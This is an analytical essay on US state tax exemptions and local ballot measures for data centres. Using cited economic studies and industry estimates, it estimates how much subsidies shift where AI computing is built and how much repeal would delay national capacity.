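Ballotpedia, which tracks American elections, counted 41 measures on 3 November and one defeat for the opponents, in Harwood, North Dakota. Miklian may have left it out because he counted only questions specifically about data centres. Harwood's measure would have required an independent review and a public hearing for any large industrial project, but would not have affected the data centre already under construction there. Voters rejected it by 325 to 105, according to *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026). The mayor, who opposed the measure, said the vote was not simply about data centres.

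Clarksville is a stronger exception because its voters approved a subsidy. Opponents collected 425 signatures to force a vote on each of two city ordinances (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*). The ordinances let the city issue up to $55 billion in bonds for the data centre, lease the project to its developers, and accept agreed payments in place of property tax. Voters upheld both on 1 December (Platt, 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*).

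Residents voted on the financing after construction had begun, so some may have felt it was too late to refuse. But they were also judging a particular offer that included payments, while the exit poll asked about a data centre in general. Some of the 76 per cent might accept one if they knew what their town would get.

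## How far subsidies change where and how fast AI computing is built

Voters and councils can block data centres in some places, but companies still compare taxes among the places that remain, so subsidies can determine which one gets a campus. Subsidies have much less effect on how fast the country adds computing capacity. Ending every state's sales-tax exemption for data centres would probably delay the growth of American AI capacity by about a month, far less than many projects wait for power.

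### How large the incentives are

Incentives equal about 2 per cent of construction investment in counties with hyperscale data centres and 62 per cent in counties with colocation centres, according to Bahar and Wright's summary for Brookings. Bahar and Wright conclude that power, land and fibre determine where hyperscale centres go, while subsidies may matter more for colocation.

The 2 per cent figure looks low for a state with a full exemption, perhaps because records of incentives are incomplete. Virginia's exemption alone saved companies 4.0 per cent of their total investment in fiscal 2025, or 13.5 per cent of what they spent on land and buildings, based on figures from the Virginia Department of Taxation. No state has a sales tax anywhere near 62 per cent, so the colocation figure probably leaves out the cost of servers or includes a few unusually large awards.

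Frontier compute also doesn't fit neatly into either group. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), Anthropic is renting 1.4 GW of capacity at five sites through Fluidstack, and outside developers own most of the buildings. These sites have landlords, like colocation centres, but each is as large as a hyperscale centre and serves a single AI company.

Comparing whole tax bills is more useful, because a state that exempts servers from one tax may charge a high rate on another. Walczak estimated what a $1 billion data centre using 32 MW would pay in state and local taxes in 12 places, assuming it received the exemptions routinely available to a centre of that size.

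| Location | First year | Each later year |
|---|---|---|
| Charlotte, North Carolina | $2.2m | $3.8m |
| Cheyenne, Wyoming | $8.3m | $6.8m |
| Columbus, Ohio | $7.9m | $7.9m |
| Papillion, Nebraska | $6.0m | $7.9m |
| Quincy, Washington | $13.5m | $11.0m |
| Atlanta, Georgia | $7.4m | $11.2m |
| Phoenix, Arizona | $16.5m | $11.3m |
| Loudoun County, Virginia | $18.6m | $12.0m |
| Irving, Texas | $15.2m | $12.6m |
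| Hillsboro, Oregon | $7.6m | $13.0m |
| Elk Grove, Illinois | $19.4m | $19.4m |
| Santa Clara County, California | $86.8m | $22.1m |

Loudoun County has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centres, even though they face a tax bill there three times Charlotte's. Companies therefore don't just go where tax is lowest. Walczak accepts that Loudoun and Silicon Valley have other attractions, but argues that the growth of data centres in Nebraska, North Carolina and Wyoming shows that tax matters too. Those states may also have had cheaper land or more available power, which weakens that evidence.

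The $8.2 million gap between Loudoun and Charlotte is less than 1 per cent of the investment, but a quarter of the $33 million that Walczak's model data centre earns each year before tax. Electricity prices would have to differ by about 2.9 cents a kilowatt-hour to offset the gap, which is more than a third of the 8.34 cents that Epoch AI uses as an average price for data centres.

Tax is an even larger cost for an AI campus, because its servers are so expensive. Epoch AI estimates that each gigawatt of server power typically costs $44 billion to build, including $30 billion of computing hardware. At the average sales-tax rate of 7.52 per cent, the tax on that hardware would be $2.3 billion. Spread over the servers' life, this is about $540 million a year, close to the $590 million a year that Epoch AI's assumptions imply for electricity.

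Power comes first in the choice of a site partly because it costs more than tax, but also because some sites can't supply enough of it, or can't do so for years. A company able to pay a higher tax bill still can't run a gigawatt campus on a grid with 200 MW to spare. *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (Ma, 2026) ranks power first, as Georgia's researchers did, with fibre connections close behind and tax incentives further down the list.

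### How often incentives decide a location

Research on business incentives in general suggests that most go to companies that would have made the same choice anyway. Bartik (2018), in *'But For' Percentages for Economic Development Incentives*, reviewed 34 estimates from 30 American studies and concluded that a typical incentive changes the decisions of between 2 and 25 per cent of the companies that receive one. He also thought many of the studies were biased towards overstating the effect.

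Jensen (2017), in *Exit options in firm-government negotiations*, studied a school-tax break for large investors that Texas has since closed. The programme offered companies similar terms everywhere, so they differed mainly in whether they could credibly threaten to leave. He estimated that only 15 per cent of the companies would have invested in another state without the tax break. In the more than 80 projects he examined in detail, it was often an open secret that the company had committed to its site before receiving the tax break. Amazon's early construction at New Carlisle suggests that it had made a similar commitment.

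Large deals may be different. In *Evaluating State and Local Business Incentives*, Slattery and Zidar (2020) call the evidence mixed. They cite one study that found incentives affected where the largest establishments went, and another that found tax exemptions had only limited effects within New York State. Slattery and Zidar themselves found some direct job gains where a subsidised company arrived, but no strong evidence of broader local growth.

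The highest of these estimates comes from Slattery (2025), in *Bidding for Firms*, which treats the competition as an auction. A company draws up a shortlist of workable sites, then tells each state what the others are offering until only one is willing to go higher. The winning state has to offer

winning subsidy = runner-up's subsidy + (profit at runner-up's site − profit at winner's site)

A state with a better site can therefore win with a smaller subsidy. Slattery used about 400 deals from 2002 to 2017, and the runner-up in each, to estimate how much companies valued each location's other qualities. The average deal was worth $150 million over ten years and came with a promise of 1,400 jobs. If no state could have offered such deals, about half the companies would have gone somewhere else, according to *Bidding for Firms*, a Microeconomic Insights summary of the paper.

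This doesn't necessarily contradict Bartik, who asked how often a typical incentive changes a decision. Many incentives are small. Slattery studied very large deals that states negotiated individually, and asked what would happen if all the offers disappeared at once.

Data-centre exemptions are similar in size to the deals Slattery studied, but most states offer them on similar terms to any company that qualifies. AI training is also easier to move than most factories, though few sites can supply a gigawatt. For a frontier campus, a reasonable guess is that one state's exemption decides the location 30 to 50 per cent of the time, as long as neighbouring states keep theirs. That range runs from Georgia's estimate for its whole data-centre industry to Slattery's estimate for large deals. Virginia's estimate of 90 per cent is hard to reconcile with any of this research.

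Nobody has measured the share for frontier campuses, so the range could easily be wrong. The range also includes 38 per cent, the share at which Virginia's exemption breaks even, so a state may know that its exemption attracts some projects without knowing whether it is making or losing money.

### Why a small saving can win a campus

Suppose a company has found two sites, one in State A and one in State B, with equally good land and enough power by the same date. For other reasons, State A's site is worth $0.5 billion more to the company. Either state could charge the average sales tax on $30 billion of hardware or exempt it.

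| Which states exempt the hardware? | Cheaper site for the company | Sales tax collected |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | State A, by $0.5bn | $2.3bn, by State A |
| Only State B | State B, by $1.8bn | None |
| Both | State A, by $0.5bn | None |

If State B has an exemption and State A doesn't, State A loses the campus. Its officials are right that they need an exemption to get it back. But once both states have one, the company builds where it would have built if neither had one, and State A has given up $2.3 billion.

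An auction would have cost State A less. State A's site was already worth $0.5 billion more than State B's, so State A could have beaten State B's exemption by offering just over $1.8 billion. A general exemption gives every company the full amount, including those that needed much less or nothing.

Each state therefore has a good reason to keep its exemption, even if all states would be better off with no exemptions. Slattery found this on a larger scale, in a study where states gave companies $40 billion and gained $13 billion in return. *Welcome the Plants, Question the Abatements* (Hill 2026), a draft paper from the American Institute for Economic Research, also cites a 2008 study by Chirinko and Wilson, which found that state investment incentives mostly move activity across state lines and create little new activity.

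Competition between states may send projects where they do more good, because a place that badly needs a project can show it by offering more. Slattery estimated that a ban on negotiated subsidies would lower total welfare, meaning company profits plus the value that states put on winning, by about 4 per cent. Subtracting what companies spend on consultants and negotiations reduces the gain from competition to 1.2 per cent. The gain would probably be smaller still for data centres, because a general tax exemption doesn't direct projects to the places that need them most.

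Ending every exemption would still change where data centres are built, because exemptions hide large differences in sales-tax rates. Oregon has no sales tax, while Louisiana's average combined rate is over 9 per cent, so repeal would give Oregon an advantage over Louisiana of almost $3 billion on $30 billion of hardware. States that don't tax business equipment would gain in the same way. In Slattery's model of manufacturers and other firms, many Midwestern and Southern states would lose most of the companies they had attracted with subsidies if subsidies ended, while New York, California, Texas and Virginia would keep all of theirs or gain some.

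### The saving is worth about eight weeks of ordinary rent

Companies choosing between two sites also care about when each can open. None of these studies converts a tax break into an equivalent delay, but published figures make a rough calculation possible:

equivalent delay in weeks = 52 × saving × cost of campus ÷ yearly value of campus

Virginia's 4 per cent saving on a $44 billion campus is $1.76 billion. The campus could cost a little more. Foxconn, which makes AI servers, expects a cost of up to $47 billion per gigawatt for Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. Nvidia's chief executive has put the cost at as much as $50 billion, The Information reported.

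The yearly value varies much more. *SpaceX 10GW in 2027*, written by Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos (2026) for the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts ordinary rent at about $12 billion per gigawatt a year. They thought a large block of capacity available within months could rent for up to $50 billion. By their model, OpenAI or Anthropic could earn more than $100 billion a year from a gigawatt by selling other businesses access to its AI models.

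| Use of the campus | Yearly value | Delay if servers are already paid for | Delay if spending can wait too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented at an ordinary price | $12bn | 7.6 weeks | 26 weeks |
| Rented when large blocks are scarce | $50bn | 1.8 weeks | 2.2 weeks |
| Used to sell AI models' output | $100bn | 0.9 weeks | 1.0 week |

For the shorter delays, the table counts all the revenue as lost, which is about right for a company whose servers are going out of date while they wait for power. A company that hasn't bought its servers yet can put off the spending, so it loses only the profit. The last column therefore subtracts the $8.5 billion a year that Epoch AI estimates it costs to own and run a one-gigawatt campus.

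The $12 billion figure has the most support. The same analysts estimate that Microsoft rents capacity to OpenAI for about $14 billion per gigawatt a year. OpenAI's own revenue was running at about $21 billion a year at the start of 2026, based on figures in *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). Dividing that by Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's 2025 capacity, 1.9 GW, gives a similar result of about $11 billion per gigawatt.

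The $100 billion figure comes from a simulation in which chips serve paying customers all the time. Real companies also need chips for training and for free users, and they have to pay researchers. SemiAnalysis published all these estimates in August 2026, before AI shares fell that autumn, and scarce capacity may not stay so expensive.

At ordinary rents the result also depends on how long the servers last. If companies replace them after three years, Epoch AI's estimate of the yearly cost rises to about $13 billion, which is more than the rent. A landlord in that position would lose nothing by waiting, but also wouldn't have a good reason to build. The companies now rushing to build must therefore expect higher rents, longer-lasting servers or both.

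For a company that has bought its servers and expects an ordinary return, a Virginia-style exemption is worth about as much as getting power two months sooner. The company would do better in a state without an exemption if that state could supply power three months sooner. The exemption can therefore decide between sites that would open at about the same time, but it can't make up for a two-year wait for power.

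Rents for scarce computing capacity support the same conclusion. If Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues are right, some customers will pay four times the ordinary rent to get a large block of computing within three to five months. A 4 per cent saving on construction is small compared with that premium.

### Ending every exemption would cost about a month

A repeal in one state mainly moves projects to others. Repeals in every state would make computing more expensive across the country, which could slow the buildout. Arizona has already paused its exemption for three years, and nine other states are considering halting theirs, according to TechRadar's *A torrent of states are repealing data center tax exemptions*. TechRadar also cites an estimate from The Information that the repeals could raise costs by more than 7 per cent.

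Suppose equipment became 7 per cent more expensive everywhere and companies kept their budgets the same. They could buy 1/1.07 as much of it, so they would add 6.5 per cent less computing capacity. To turn this into a delay, let p be the price increase and g the number of times that capacity multiplies in a year. The delay in years is

ln(1 + p) ÷ ln(g)

Epoch AI found that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that rate, companies would reach any given level of quarterly additions 27 days later than they otherwise would.

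The 2.5-fold growth rate applies to new capacity, while total capacity includes what companies have already installed. But if every future addition is 6.5 per cent smaller, total capacity gradually falls behind by about the same 27 days, and the delay then stops growing. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* also reports that total capacity grew 2.6 times in a year, which would give almost the same delay.

| Assumptions | Fall in capacity added | Delay |
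|---|---|---|
| Equipment costs 7% more; growth of 2.5 times a year | 6.5% | 27 days |
| The same, but the fixed budget also covers buildings | 4.6% | 19 days |
| Growth of 3 times a year | 6.5% | 22 days |
| Growth slows to 1.5 times a year | 6.5% | 61 days |

The second row is lower because a sales tax on equipment doesn't raise the cost of the building. The third row is closer to OpenAI's position, as its capacity grew about threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. The last row shows that the same tax causes a longer delay when growth is slow.

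Fixed budgets are a simplifying assumption, and real companies might respond more or less strongly to price. A company that badly needs computing might pay the extra 7 per cent and buy as many servers as before, so there would be no delay. If each 1 per cent rise in price led companies to buy 2 per cent less, the delay would double to 54 days. According to 2005 research that Walczak cites, cutting states' taxes on business inputs by a quarter would increase the stock of equipment and buildings by 1.2 per cent. Although that estimate covers the whole economy, it also suggests that the effect is real but fairly small.

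### When the delay would be longer

Both calculations could be too low if companies are short of money, but Epoch AI concluded in August 2026 that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. Its main evidence was that lenders had supplied nearly $50 billion for Anthropic's expansion, much of it before the company's revenue surged.

AI shares then fell sharply in the autumn, which may have made lenders and investors more cautious. Even the largest companies have less spare cash than they did. In June, an analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026.

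Anthropic's loans show how much financing terms can matter. Investors lent $24 billion at 5.75 per cent with the chip company Broadcom covering much of the risk, but wanted 8.5 per cent on a $4.5 billion portion without that protection. Investors in that portion would also be repaid later in a default, so Broadcom's support explains only part of the gap. On a $30 billion loan for servers, repaid in equal instalments over five years, an extra 2.75 percentage points would cost about $2.5 billion, compared with $2.1 billion for a 7 per cent sales tax on the servers. If lenders lost confidence, it could therefore hurt a builder as much as the repeal of its sales tax exemption, and both could happen together.

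Smaller builders that borrow heavily are the most exposed to the tax. If lenders advance 80 per cent of the price of servers but nothing towards the tax on them, a builder needs $20 of its own money for each $100 of servers, and a 7 per cent tax raises that to $27. With the same cash, it can buy 26 per cent fewer servers, a delay of almost four months at the usual growth rate. If the builder had a reliable tenant, a lender might cover the tax as well, and the effect would be much smaller.

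An article in The Information promoting a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda described capital as the primary bottleneck in the AI buildout. These companies rent out AI computing and are much smaller than Amazon or Microsoft. Their position suggests that a repeal could shift business from smaller builders to larger ones, but it doesn't settle whether money limits the industry as a whole.

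Projects could also move abroad. If one in twenty did, on top of the 6.5 per cent fall, the delay to American capacity would grow from 27 days to about 47. The world's capacity wouldn't fall further, because the chips would still run abroad. The move would matter for national security and local tax revenue, but would make little difference to someone who uses an AI model over the internet.

Sudden repeals in only some states may cause a different kind of delay, since a company that abandons a site can lose its place in the queue for a grid connection. Epoch AI points out that an empty field can't simply replace a site with power, permits and equipment on order. But the company can usually stay and pay the tax. On the earlier figures, moving to save 4 per cent makes sense only if it delays the project by less than about two months, or six months for a company that can put off its spending.

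### Chips, power and permits

The 27-day estimate could also be too high. If factories can't make enough AI chips, a sales tax may not reduce the number installed at all. Other buyers would take the chips that some American buyers gave up, though sellers might have to accept slightly lower prices. An earlier entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, from March 2026, identified advanced packaging, which joins the parts of a chip together, and fast memory as limits on production in 2025. While such limits last, part of the value of a state's exemption may go to chipmakers, who can charge more because their customers pay less tax.

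Shortages of power and permits delay projects directly. A delay to every project has a large effect when capacity is growing so quickly.

| What happens to every project | Capacity added on a given date |
|---|---|
| Equipment costs 7% more | 6.5% lower |
| Three months' delay | 20% lower |
| Six months' delay | 37% lower |
| One year's delay | 60% lower |

With fixed budgets, equipment would have to be two and a half times as expensive to reduce computing capacity as much as a year's delay. The table overstates the usual effect of delay, because a power shortage in one region doesn't hold up projects everywhere, and companies can send their chips to whichever site is ready. Even so, if only a fifth of capacity were a year late, the loss would be 12 per cent, almost twice the effect of ending every exemption.

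Delays of that length are plausible. Epoch AI reports that companies can take the largest AI data centres from empty land to operation in under two years, while a power plant or transmission line often takes longer. In counties between 2010 and 2024, Ma found signs that new generating capacity arrived about three years after a county's first data centre. The estimate for that year is too uncertain to rule out no effect, but three years is a typical time to build a large plant and connect it to the grid.

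A company can shorten the wait by generating its own power, as xAI did at Colossus 2. Its turbine site in Southaven grew from 27 turbines in February 2026 to 69 in July, with more than 1.2 GW of capacity, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues. SpaceX's next data centre, MiniHard, started going up in March, and Ontiveros and colleagues expected it to reach 450 to 500 MW about five months later. They think SpaceX could have about 10 GW by the end of 2027, but only if it searches the whole country for land with access to gas and easy permits, and they don't treat tax as a limit.

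Permits can slow even a company with its own turbines. New York's pause on environmental permits may last about a year, much longer than the delay from losing a tax break. A pause in one state harms national capacity less than the table implies, because companies can build elsewhere. The effect would be much larger if the states with the most spare power paused permits at the same time.

States can speed up the building of AI computing more by helping with power and permits than by exempting data centres from sales tax, and they lose no tax revenue by doing so. Louisiana gave this kind of help when it approved Entergy's gas plants early, as did Mississippi when it was lenient over xAI's turbines.
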